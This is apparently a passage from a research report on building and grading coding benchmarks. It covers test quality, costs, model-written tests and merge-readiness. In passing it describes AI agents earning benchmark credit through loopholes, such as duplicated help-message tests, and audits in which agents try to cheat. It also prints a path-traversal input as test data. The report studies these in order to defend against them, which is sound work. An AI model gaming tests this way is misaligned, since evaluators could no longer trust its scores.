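Builders then have to check that the tests accept correct solutions they didn't think of. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), based on experience with Terminal-Bench, another command-line benchmark, warns against writing tests backwards from the author's own solution. It suggests watching AI agents attempt the task and making the tests accept any other approach that works. If every agent fails, the builder can temporarily add hints that name the intended method. If the agents still fail, the builder should re-examine the tests.

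*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter routine at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Each task's author writes a deliberately wrong solution and tries to get it past the grader. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, to check that it passes. A Cognition researcher reviews every task, and most tasks go back for changes more than once.

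Test suites still need maintenance after release. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, had to pin each one to an exact version, because maintainers keep repairing tasks and tests, and the number of passing programs depends on the version. Each repair makes the benchmark more accurate but makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

### Hours and pay

Few benchmarks report labour costs, and the reported costs cover different work. The costs for *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark for translating data-science code, include writing the translations as well as verifying them. FrontierCode's hours include writing rules for judging the style and scope of a change.

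| Benchmark | Expert hours per task |
|---|---|
| ORCA, small tasks | 0.6 |
| ORCA, whole projects | 2.5 |
| ClassEval | 5 |
| FrontierCode | more than 40 |
| Terminal-Bench, some of the best tasks | well over 40 |

ORCA took about 1,400 hours, or about $33,600 at its pay rate of $24 an hour. FrontierCode's 150 tasks took at least 40 hours each on average, or at least 6,000 hours in total. That would cost at least $144,000 at ORCA's rate, but the tasks came from maintainers of well-known software projects, who probably charge more. At $100 an hour, the cost would be at least $600,000.

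SWE-bench Verified took a lot of labour even though its tests already existed. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks as an entrance test for reviewers. The 93 developers who passed then reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, for a total of about 5,100 reviews to get 500 usable tasks. Assuming each review took half an hour, the reviews took about 2,550 hours, or five hours per usable task, which is as long as it took to build a ClassEval task from scratch.

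Much of this effort was spent on tasks that OpenAI then discarded. It removed a task if any one of the three reviewers raised a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of them. This rule is cautious, but it wastes sound tasks. If each reviewer independently had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound task, three reviewers would discard 14% of the sound ones.

The reviews still missed many faults, and finding them in the 2026 audits took additional labour. OpenAI collected at least 828 further reviews for SWE-bench Verified (six or more for each of 138 tasks) and 1,430 for SWE-bench Pro (five for each of 286). OpenAI reports that the engineers in the second audit agreed in 74% of cases with the kinds of fault that AI agents had identified, so some of this work may become cheaper.

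### What it costs to run the tests

Running tests on short programs takes little computing time. Grading 200 programs for each HumanEval problem takes about 315,000 test runs with the original tests and about 25 million with HumanEval+. If each run takes one millisecond, the HumanEval+ runs take about seven hours on one processor core. If each took 200 milliseconds, the minimum time limit in EvalPlus, they would take 58 days. Graders can shorten this by stopping at a program's first failure and spreading the work over many cores.

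For changes to real codebases, the agent's own work usually costs much more than the tests. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, built 242 tasks from records of developers working with AI agents. Each task has about 12 tests on average. They ran 12 combinations of model and agent software three times on each task, for 8,712 runs in total. An average run processed between 0.86 and 5.67 million input tokens, depending on the combination. The three attempts disagreed in 22.8% of cases, so running each task only once would have been risky.

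Longer tasks are even more expensive. The FrontierSWE benchmark has 34 tasks that run for up to 20 hours each, and every model attempts each task five times, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. That is up to 3,400 hours per model. Epoch AI also reports that a single 14-hour run by Claude Opus 4.7 on another benchmark, MirrorCode, cost $251. If each FrontierSWE run cost the same, evaluating one model would cost about $43,000. When runs are this expensive, saving money on tests is a false economy, because weak tests limit how much can be learned from each run.

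### Automated strengthening

Adding tests to an existing benchmark with a language model is far cheaper than building new tasks. SWE-ABS cost $2.50 per task, or $1,250 for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 251 tasks, so each strengthened task cost $4.98. Yu and colleagues put the equivalent figure for UTBoost at $80, because it cost $1.60 per task but strengthened only 10 tasks by their count.

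The $80 figure probably overstates UTBoost's cost per inadequately tested task found. In the original UTBoost study, Yu and colleagues found 26 such tasks in the same benchmark, which would make the cost about $31 per task. The $80 figure uses a later count, which includes a task only if the new tests reject a patch from one of 30 newer systems.

Both figures also leave out human labour. For UTBoost, two researchers reviewed the suspicious cases. The tests also took 300 hours of server time. For SWE-ABS, researchers inspected all 500 tasks and corrected the tests for 53. Even ten minutes per task at ORCA's hourly rate would add $2,000, more than the cost of the model calls. That would bring the total to about $13 per strengthened task, which is still very cheap, but only because others had already paid for the tasks, environments and reference solutions.

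### Functions and numerical code

Functions whose output depends only on their input take the least work to test. For the largest-number task, a tester can check that the answer is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. This check works for any non-empty list, so the tester doesn't have to write any expected outputs. The tester can then run it on all 780 lists of one to four whole numbers from −2 to 2, which is about as many tests as HumanEval+ has per problem. These include lists of only negative numbers and lists with repeated numbers, but the tests would still miss a function that starts its running maximum at −1,000.

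Testing takes more work once a program stores data between calls, because the tester has to consider what the program should leave unchanged as well as what it should return. In one ClassEval task, a vending machine simulation, the tests simulate buying a Coke for $1.25 and check that the remaining balance is 0 and that the stock has fallen from 10 to 9. Another test requests a pizza, which the machine doesn't sell, and checks that the stock hasn't changed.

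The difficult part of testing numerical code is deciding how close an answer must be, because rounding can make two correct programs disagree in the last digits. A fixed tolerance of one millionth would accept 0 when the right answer is a billionth, but it is too strict when the answer is a trillion, because neighbouring numbers of that size in the standard 64-bit format are about 0.0001 apart. Testers therefore often set the tolerance as a fraction of the answer, with a separate rule for answers near zero.

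A good test suite for numerical code also includes inputs that magnify rounding errors. The variance of 4, 7, 13 and 16 is 22.5, and adding a billion to each number shouldn't change it. But a common shortcut, which subtracts the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, works for the original numbers and fails for the larger ones. The larger numbers have squares of about 10^18, where neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 128 apart, so the shortcut can only return a multiple of 128. Designing this test takes some knowledge of numerical methods, which makes the tester's time more expensive.

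### Data and databases

Most edge cases in data work are in the data itself: missing values, duplicates, ties and records that refer to something that no longer exists. The tester has to build a small dataset that contains them and work out the right result by hand.

Suppose the task is to list customers who have never placed an order. The test database has customers 1, 2 and 3, an order from customer 1, and an order with no customer number. The right answer is customers 2 and 3. A natural SQL query selects customers whose number is "not in" the list of customer numbers on orders. SQL treats the missing number as unknown, so whether 2 or 3 is in the list is also unknown, and the query returns no customers. Without the incomplete order, the faulty query would pass. The test should also accept the results in any sequence, since the task doesn't specify one.

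Larger data projects also have connections between stages, so an error in one file may only show up in another. ORCA's reviewers spent an hour verifying each project-level task, four times as long as for a small one.

### User interfaces

A program can present the right result in many layouts, so a test that expects a button at a fixed position will reject good programs. Checking the result outside the interface is safer. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) does this for applications that run in a text terminal. A person or an AI agent works through a task by pressing keys, and the grading software can then run a separate command and compare its output with the expected output. In 30 of the 84 tasks, the instructions, the files and the expected result also contain a short code unique to the task, so that the check verifies that task's result.

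A similar test would suit a sign-up form written by a model. It could find the "Create account" button by its label, click it twice in quick succession, and check that the database contains exactly one new account. This takes more work to set up and run than testing a function because the test has to start a browser, a server and a database. It also doesn't check whether the text is readable. Checking that requires screenshots, and either a person to look at them or a rule for how much they may differ.

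### Concurrent programs and flaky tests

A program that does several things at once may fail only under certain timings. Suppose an account holds $100 and two withdrawals of $80 arrive together. A faulty program may read the balance for both before it subtracts either, so both succeed. If this happens in one run out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

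Forcing the unlucky timing is more efficient. The test can connect the program to a fake database that holds back its first answer until the second request for the balance arrives. But a correct program may lock the account during the first withdrawal, which stops the second request from arriving. The fake database has to stop waiting after a second or so, or the test will hang and reject the correct program. The program passes only if exactly one withdrawal succeeds and the final balance is $20.

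Programs that run across several computers have further edge cases, because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. A test might deliver the same payment request twice and check that the customer pays only once.

Timing also makes tests unreliable. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same program. If a suite has 50 tests and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs, it rejects about 5% of correct programs. Running the suite up to three times and accepting any pass makes such rejections very rare. But a program with a real timing bug that fails half the time would then pass 87.5% of the time, up from 50%.

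It is better to remove the cause, for example by giving the program a fixed clock, a fixed sequence of "random" numbers and a fresh copy of its files. Bercovich also recommends running the tests hundreds of times before release and allowing no failures. By the formula for random tests, 300 clean runs give 95% confidence that the suite fails at random less than 1% of the time. This is practical for a suite that takes seconds but slow for one that takes an hour.

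### Performance

A speed test needs large inputs that make the program's particular method slow. Quicksort, a common sorting method, splits a list around one chosen element. A simple version that always chooses the first element needs about 2 million comparisons to sort 100,000 numbers in random order, but about 5 billion if the numbers are already sorted. A tester who tries only random lists will miss this problem, and another program may have a different worst case.

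Time limits can also be flaky, because a fast program may miss the limit on a busy computer. One remedy is to time the program on 100,000 sorted numbers and again on 200,000. The time roughly doubles for an efficient method and quadruples for the slow quicksort, whatever the speed of the computer. The tester can reject programs whose time more than triples, and repeat the measurement to reduce noise. The CodeContests tests were also weak on speed, passing many programs that were too slow but few that gave wrong answers.

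### Security

In security, an attacker chooses the input and wants the program to fail. A fault that affects one input in a trillion hardly matters to ordinary users, but an attacker will use that input every time. Random tests therefore give a poor estimate of how secure a program is.

Suppose a program lets users download files from one folder. An attacker might ask for `../secret.txt`, where `../` means "go up one folder". A programmer might guard against this by deleting every `../` from the request, but that would turn `....//secret.txt` into `../secret.txt`. A good test puts a file containing a unique code outside the permitted folder, tries many forms of the request, and fails the program if the code ever appears in a reply. It should also request a permitted file, since a program that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

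The check is simple and accepts any sound defence. The list of attacks takes more work, because a specialist has to write it and it goes out of date as people discover new attacks.

### More tasks or better tests?

Hand-written tests seem to be better than tests taken from pull requests, but estimates of the difference vary widely. Datacurve put the error rates of the hand-written tests in its DeepSWE benchmark at about 1% or less, far below those of SWE-bench Pro. Lu, Zeng and colleagues found much higher rates for both benchmarks when they had the model GPT-6 Astra judge 150 patches from each:

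| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches accepted | 40% | 20% |
| Correct patches rejected | 33% | 28% |
| All verdicts that were wrong | 36% | 21% |
| Score according to the tests | 54.7% | 26.0% |
| Score according to the judge | 53.3% | 12.0% |

The 28% is very uncertain, because the judge may have been too strict and it found only 18 correct patches for DeepSWE. DeepSWE still had fewer wrong verdicts in both studies, but its score was further from the judge's because nearly all its errors were false acceptances. In SWE-bench Pro, false acceptances and false rejections almost cancelled out.

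Bercovich argues that most benchmarks would be better off with fewer, better tasks. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) emphasises the opposite problem, that building tasks by hand limits their number and the subjects they cover, and it automates the work. Both have a point, because a score has two kinds of error. Adding tasks reduces the error that comes from having a limited number of them, but it doesn't reduce the error from wrong verdicts if the new tasks have equally bad tests.

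Suppose a team has 2,000 hours to spend. The next table shows three ways to use them, with assumed error rates for the tests. The last three columns give the typical error in the score, in percentage points, for models that are truly right 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. (This is the root-mean-square error, which combines the bias from wrong verdicts with the chance error from sampling tasks.)

| Tasks | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | 20% model | 50% model | 80% model |
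|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 2 hours each | 20% | 10% | 14.1 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 200 at 10 hours each | 8% | 4% | 6.4 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 50 at 40 hours each | 2% | 1% | 6.0 | 7.1 | 5.7 |

The middle option is best for two of the three models and nearly best for the third. The large benchmark does badly with the weak model because that model writes many wrong programs, which the tests can wrongly accept. The small benchmark has accurate tests, but its scores depend too much on which 50 tasks the team chose. Different error rates would change these results, so they don't show that 200 tasks is the best size in general.

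SWE-bench Verified already has enough tasks that better tests would help more than extra ones. At a score of 75%, the chance error from having only 500 tasks is about 1.9 points, whereas the developers' full test suites lowered scores by an average of 4.5 points and SWE-ABS lowered them by an average of 14.6. Tests that reject correct solutions offset some of the inflation from weak tests, by an amount that varies between models. FrontierSWE has too few tasks. With only 34, the chance error could be as large as 8.6 points for a model that scores 50%, however good the grading is.

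The choice is a little easier if the aim is only to compare two models on the same tasks. Much of the chance error then cancels, because both models attempt the same easy and hard tasks. Bias from weak tests may remain, because tests tend to accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs. A large benchmark with weak tests can therefore give a very precise but biased estimate of the difference between the models.

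A team can also combine the two approaches by grading everything with cheap tests and then carefully checking a random sample of the verdicts. In the example with 1,000 tasks and a model that is right half the time, checking 100 programs and subtracting the average error would remove the bias and reduce the typical error from 5.2 points to about 4. The team would have to repeat the check for each new model, since error rates differ. The sample also has to be random. *TerminalWorld* has 1,530 tasks and a carefully reviewed subset of 200, but the selection favoured tasks with longer command sequences and specialised tools, so results on the subset can't show how often the tests are wrong on the other 1,330.

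## Can language models write the tests?

Language models can write good tests for short programs when a trusted reference solution supplies the right answers. The model only has to generate inputs, and researchers can measure the quality of the tests by running them on programs already known to be right or wrong. Writing tests from a specification alone is harder, because the model also has to work out the correct output for each input. If it gets an output wrong, the test will reject correct programs.

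### Inventing inputs for contest problems

Programming contests are a good place to try the easier job of writing only the test inputs. Contest sites keep most of their official tests secret, but researchers have collected millions of submissions that the sites marked right or wrong. Researchers can take expected outputs from the correct submissions and use the wrong ones to see what the tests miss.

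The hard part is producing inputs that follow the rules of the problem. For example, a problem might ask for an order in which to do a list of tasks, some of which must come before others. A random change to a valid input might make task A depend on task B and B depend on A. Then no order works, and a correct program may crash.

DeepMind made most of the CodeContests tests by altering existing inputs in this way. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked 1.18 million of these tests and found that only 67.1% were valid. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. The two main causes were invalid inputs and tests that accepted only one answer to problems with several, such as the task-ordering problem. The check in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* found that only 4% of passing programs were wrong, but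 it could not have revealed that correct programs were being rejected, because DeepMind's team read only programs that had passed.

To avoid these faults, Wang and colleagues had a language model write three programs for each problem:

- A generator produces inputs of a requested size and kind. A model can't type out a network with a million points, but it can write a short program that does.
- A validator checks each input against the rules in the problem statement. If an input breaks a rule, the error message goes back to the model, which corrects the generator.
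- A checker decides whether an output is right when a problem has several right answers.

The validator can also be wrong. If it rejects the sample inputs in the problem statement, the model has to fix it. But no automatic check catches a validator that leaves out a rule, so a few invalid inputs still get through.

Wang and colleagues tested the result on 1.72 million submissions. With an average of 25 tests per problem, a quarter of the original number, over 80% more problems met their accuracy standard on both correct and wrong submissions. With 98 tests, the number of such problems almost doubled.

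The method in *HARDTESTGEN* also designs inputs to expose particular mistakes. The model describes some plausible but bad solutions, works out when each would fail or run too slowly, and writes a generator for those cases. One example is a problem that asks for the total distance from every point in a tree to its root. A slow solution walks to the root from each point separately. In a tree of 100,000 points built by attaching each new point to a random earlier one, a typical walk takes about a dozen steps, so the program needs about a million steps in all. If the points form a single chain, which a random generator would almost never produce, the program needs about 5 billion.

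These generators make a large difference on hard problems. When the tests contained only inputs that the model had written out directly, 47% of the GPT-4o programs that passed the tests for the hardest problems were correct. Adding random generators raised this to 77%, and adding the targeted ones raised it to 82%. The model calls cost $0.23 per problem.

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared five sets of tests on 7,538 problems, using 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct. One set, TACO, uses inputs that a model wrote directly.

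| Tests | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% |

All five test sets rejected correct programs more often than they accepted wrong ones, but the rates depend heavily on the problems and programs. In the HardTests team's own experiment with human submissions, their tests rejected only 7% of correct programs. The AutoCode team also ran the comparison in which AutoCode performed best.

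AutoCode puts more effort into the validator. The model writes three versions, and the system keeps the one that best separates valid from invalid inputs in a set of 40, 30 of which break a rule only slightly. On programs that language models wrote for 720 newer problems, AutoCode's tests accepted 1.3% of the wrong ones and rejected 1.2% of the correct ones. The mistakes were concentrated on a few problems, and every verdict matched the contest site's on 85.6% of the 720 problems. These are very good tests by the standards of published benchmarks. *CodeHacker* (2026) continues this line of work with an agent that looks for inputs that break submitted programs.

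### When a correct solution fails a new test

Even with trusted solutions, someone has to decide what a failure means. To train models to write faster code, Chambon and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write input generators for CodeContests problems. They ran the generated inputs through human solutions that had passed the original tests, and kept a batch of 15 inputs only if at least two solutions agreed on every output.

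In a random sample of 300 problems, this method produced tests for 257. The share of wrong solutions that passed fell on 120 of these and stayed the same on the other 137. On average, it fell from 8.27% to 2.11%. But the share of previously verified solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%.

Some of those solutions were wrong. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong solutions that had been passing, and only three verified solutions failed. The researchers checked the problem by hand and concluded that the new tests had corrected bad labels. On other problems, the drop was too large to explain this way. A new input might break one of the problem's rules, take too long to process, or have several right answers. If many similar solutions fail the same test, they may share a bug, or the test may be invalid.

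Chambon and colleagues settled most cases with thresholds. They removed tests on which too many verified solutions failed or ran out of time, then dropped any problem whose remaining tests still rejected more than a quarter of the verified solutions or accepted more than 5% of the wrong ones. The figures above predate this filtering. The thresholds make the labels cleaner, but they can leave mostly problems that were easy to test.

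### Writing tests from a specification

When a language model writes tests without a reference solution, it can also get the expected outputs wrong. In *PaT*, Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small model, write about seven tests for each HumanEval problem. All the tests were right on 63% of the problems, and on the rest, a correct program would have failed at least one test.

Larger models write far fewer wrong tests, but their suites still miss a lot. Egashira and colleagues measured this with TestSuiteBench, which covers 165 command-line applications written in Rust, Go, C or C++. For each application, they had GPT-5.6 Sol write a specification, typically about 5,600 words long, describing all the behaviour covered by an existing test suite. They revised the specification until unclear or misleading wording accounted for fewer than 5% of the failures in trial runs. Coding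 agents also made about 74 mutants of each application, each breaking one requirement.

Each agent sees only the specification and has up to six hours to write a test suite. Egashira and colleagues run the suite on the original application and discard any test that fails, since a test that always fails would kill every mutant. They compute the mutation score from the remaining tests. In a separate run, each agent writes the application from the same specification.

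| Agent's model | Mutants killed | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its own application | Cost of test suite | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 | 37.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 | 19.0 |
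| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 | 4.0 |

Working from the specifications, Claude Opus 5 built applications that passed 92% of the reference tests, but the tests it wrote missed nearly half of the mutants.

To test whether the agents did worse because they were unsure of the correct outputs, Egashira and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol run the original application while it wrote the tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could look up the correct output for any input it thought of, so its main weakness must have been choosing what to test. They tried this only with Sol, so other models might benefit more.

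### The missed second path

The faulty command mentioned earlier, which ignores its second file path, is a mutant of the `run` command in ast-grep, a program that searches source code for patterns. Suppose the files `a.js` and `b.js` each contain one match:

| Files given to the command | Correct program | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| `a.js` | 1 match | 1 match |
| `a.js` and `b.js` | 2 matches | 1 match |

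Opus tested two files and Sol only one. Sol didn't need to know the program's code to catch the fault, because the specification mentions multiple paths. Egashira and colleagues found that the agents often tested the main functions but left out combinations of inputs and edge cases.

A test can also use the right input but check too little of the output. Another ast-grep command writes a script that helps a command shell complete what the user is typing. One mutant writes a script for the Zsh shell when the user asks for one for the Elvish shell. Opus wrote a test that requested an Elvish script but checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed.

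Sol's suites had about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites, while Opus's were only 9% smaller than the reference suites. Raising Sol's reasoning setting from the lowest level to the highest increased the share of mutants its tests killed from 31.3% to 46.5%, and the cost per application from $0.45 to $2.40.

Tests with a mutation score of 55% may catch more than 55% of ordinary bugs, because most of these mutants fail just one of the hundreds of tests in the reference suite and so are unusually hard to catch. But the benchmark's specifications are much more detailed than most developers' documentation. On 30 applications with extensive official documentation, Sol's mutation score was 25.5% with the benchmark's specifications and 4.0% with the official documents.

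With 96% of tests valid, a suite of 600 still contains about 24 that a correct program would fail. Egashira and colleagues could remove these tests because they had the original application. For a new program with no reference, nobody would know which tests to remove, and a grader that required every test to pass would reject every correct program.

### Telling right patches from wrong ones

Tests for changes to existing software have to work for many different solutions. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 82,579 patches that coding agents wrote for 619 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. The official tests accepted 27,749 of them and rejected 54,830. The researchers asked agents to write new tests for each task, then ran these tests on the original code, the reference patch and all the collected patches.

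Many earlier benchmarks for test writing check only whether a suite fails on the original code and passes with the reference patch. This result appears in the table as "issue reproduced". The last column gives the share of tasks on which the suite did this and also correctly accepted or rejected every other patch.

| Agent's model | Issue reproduced | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Everything right |
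|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The best of the twelve configurations tested scored 9.2%, but the measure is extremely strict. The average task has 133 patches, so even a suite with an independent 99% chance of classifying each patch correctly would get them all right only 26% of the time. The differences between the top three models are too small to be statistically reliable.

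The separate rates for correct and wrong patches are more informative. Sol's tests accepted only half of the correct patches, so they would be a poor grader even though they rejected most of the wrong ones. Opus 5 scores 0.53 and Sol 0.39 on Youden's J, the earlier measure of how well tests separate right programs from wrong ones. Both scores count suites that gave no clear verdict as mistaken.

The official tests can be wrong as well. Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose official tests looked too weak or too closely tied to the reference patch, but some disagreements between Sol's tests and the official ones remain hard to judge. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start if a setting listed more than one address. Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests had rejected for putting them in a different order. It also required an error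 message when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests had accepted. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so a person writing the tests would also have had to guess.

It also seems possible to train models to write better tests. Lu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on records of agents writing tests, chosen because the tests had separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The share of tasks on which the model got everything right rose from 1.3% to 3.9%. Its average resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified also rose from 67.5% to 71.8%, although the extra training data may account for some of that gain.

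### A benchmark with machine-written tests

Some benchmarks already use tests written by an agent to grade other agents. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives an agent a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with its documentation. The agent must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite.

According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent that wrote the tests could explore each program's source code, its existing tests and the running program. It used line coverage to find untested parts. Each test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy program. The second requirement is easy to meet, since a test that only checks for a help message would probably do so.

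The expected outputs come from the original program, so a test can require accidental behavior. Egashira and colleagues, who took their reference suites from ProgramBench, found tests that passed only if the program crashed at an exact position in its source code, such as line 24, column 40 of `src/main.rs`. A rewritten program is very unlikely to crash at the same place. They also excluded 35 of the 200 programs because too many of the tests needed internet access, used excessive computing resources or gave inconsistent results.

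Vetto, a company that audited ProgramBench, has released 50 tasks of its own with the same design. It says it has added controls for duplicated tests, faulty environments, unfair requirements, and loopholes that let an agent earn credit without doing the work. Duplicates matter because ProgramBench also reports the share of tests passed. If 30 of 100 tests check the same help message, an agent can earn 30% of the credit by reproducing that message.

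In Vetto's process, five models write tests in up to 15 separate attempts, and a further step removes redundant tests. Other agents then look for faults and try to cheat, and people make the final decisions. This is the company's own account, but the faults Egashira and colleagues found support its view that machine-written suites need this kind of checking.

### Do the test writer and the solver share blind spots?

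The main argument for letting models write tests is cost. Tests for all 26,600 problems in HardTests would cost about $6,000 at $0.23 per problem. People would need 133,000 hours at ClassEval's rate of five hours per task. The comparison is a little unfair, because ClassEval's five hours include writing the task and its solution, but no benchmark maker could pay for that much expert labour. SWE-ABS was also cheap for what it found, at $2.50 per task.

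The main worry is that a model's tests will share its mistakes. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders "over $100", and a model takes this to include orders of exactly $100. It may write a program that gives the discount at $100 and a test that expects it, so the incorrect program passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* compares this to a common-mode failure in engineering, where two components fail together for the same reason. Having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading from the first one's code or notes. One model was already doing both jobs in *CodeT* (2022), where it wrote candidate programs and the tests for choosing among them.

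There is good evidence that models write worse tests after seeing faulty code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports that such tests often repeat the code's faults, and that their fault detection rate was only 14%, significantly lower than for tests written independently. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found a similar effect, though the models seemed less misled by their own code than by code from elsewhere. The obvious precaution is to have the model write the tests without seeing the code.

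That may not be enough if the model misreads the specification the same way twice. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from the specification alone. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the suites passed a correct program written by people. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate, but its suites failed only 13% of the wrong programs it had written for the same requests. They were therefore more likely to reject a correct human program than one of the model's own wrong ones, which is what a shared misreading would produce. However, the 13% comes from seven codebases, with a 95% interval of 1% to 29%, and another model's suites failed 84% of its own wrong programs.

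But a more direct comparison suggests that models are not especially blind to their own mistakes. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) used each model's tests to screen every model's repairs to code that had stopped working after a software library changed. On average, wrong repairs got through at a slightly lower rate when the same model wrote both the repair and the tests (16.1%) than when the models were different (18.7%). The ability of the test writer seemed to matter more. Tests from the small model Qwen3-8B let through 24% of wrong repairs, while those from the study's separate test writer let through 7%.

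Different models may also have similar blind spots, in which case switching models would help little. In TestSuiteBench, Egashira and colleagues compared the mutants killed by test suites from three companies' models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus's suite alone killed 54%, and the three suites together killed 59%. If their misses had been unrelated, only about 18% of the mutants would have survived all three suites, but 41% did. Some mutants are harder to catch than others, and people might have missed many of the same ones, so not all of this overlap is peculiar to language models. Still, it suggests that adding tests from a second or third company's model gives little extra protection.

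Tests written by models may also be better at catching models' mistakes than people's. Ma and colleagues found that errors in model-written programs cluster together while human errors are more varied, and that tests based on model-written data missed many of the human errors. The HardTests results show a similar pattern. Of the GPT-4o programs that passed HardTests, 93% were correct, compared with 88% of those that passed TACO. For human submissions, TACO did slightly better, with 81% compared with 79%. Part of the reason may be that HardTests is good at catching slow programs, and 30% of the wrong programs from models were too slow, compared with 15% of those from people.

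If a benchmark grades only models, it does little harm for its tests to miss typical human mistakes. Mistakes that most models make and most models' tests miss are more serious, because they would go undetected and inflate most models' scores, and adding more tests of the same kind would not reveal them. Wrong programs collected from earlier models can expose some of these gaps in the tests, as they did for HumanEval+, but only for mistakes that somebody has already recognised.

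## What can check programs where tests fall short?

Even a test suite with no wrong verdicts checks only part of what developers want from a patch. A patch can give the right output for every input and still be badly documented, hard to maintain or incompatible with other people's programs. Other kinds of checking can catch some of these problems, but they cost more than tests or produce errors of their own.

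### Requirements from code review

Before an open-source project accepts a change, a maintainer usually reads it and may ask for corrections. In Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, one contributor's new feature worked but changed a public format that other programs could depend on. A reviewer suggested adding a new parameter instead, and the contributor rewrote the feature that way.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned requests like this into tests in *SWE-Gate*. They took requirements from real reviews and had AI agents plant bugs in other Python projects where the same requirements would apply. In one of the 303 tasks, a function that exports tables silently accepts a data type it can't handle. The functional test checks that the repaired function raises an error, and a separate test checks the reviewer's requirement that the error message name the unsupported type.

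Four models attempted every task twice, once with the requirement in their instructions and once without it. When the instructions included the requirement, 644 patches passed the functional tests, but 221 of them (34%) violated it. When the instructions left it out, 49% of the passing patches violated it.

| Model | Passed functional tests, requirement given | Share of these that broke it | Share that broke it when not given |
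|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 30% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 36% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 54% | 79% |

The models did worst on requirements that went beyond the reported failure, such as applying a fix to all similar cases. They also passed the functional tests slightly less often when they had the extra requirement, though some of that difference could be chance because they made only one attempt per task in each condition.

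The 34% is not an estimate for ordinary patches, because he and his colleagues kept a task only if a natural-looking fix could break the requirement, which makes violations more likely. They also left out requests about naming, formatting and documentation, and any too vague to test. The remaining requests could all be tested, so the results partly support writing more tests.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

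METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has looked at qualities of code that are harder to test. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Human developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve each issue. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff read 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge.

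Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed. The reviewers didn't maintain these projects, both of which have unusually high standards. In a forum post about the results, METR advised readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously.

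For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR (2026) recruited four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 47 of the original human patches and 296 patches by five models. Most of the model patches had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below test scores on average. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

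The adjustment shrinks the gap from 35 points to 24, but the smaller figure is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points.

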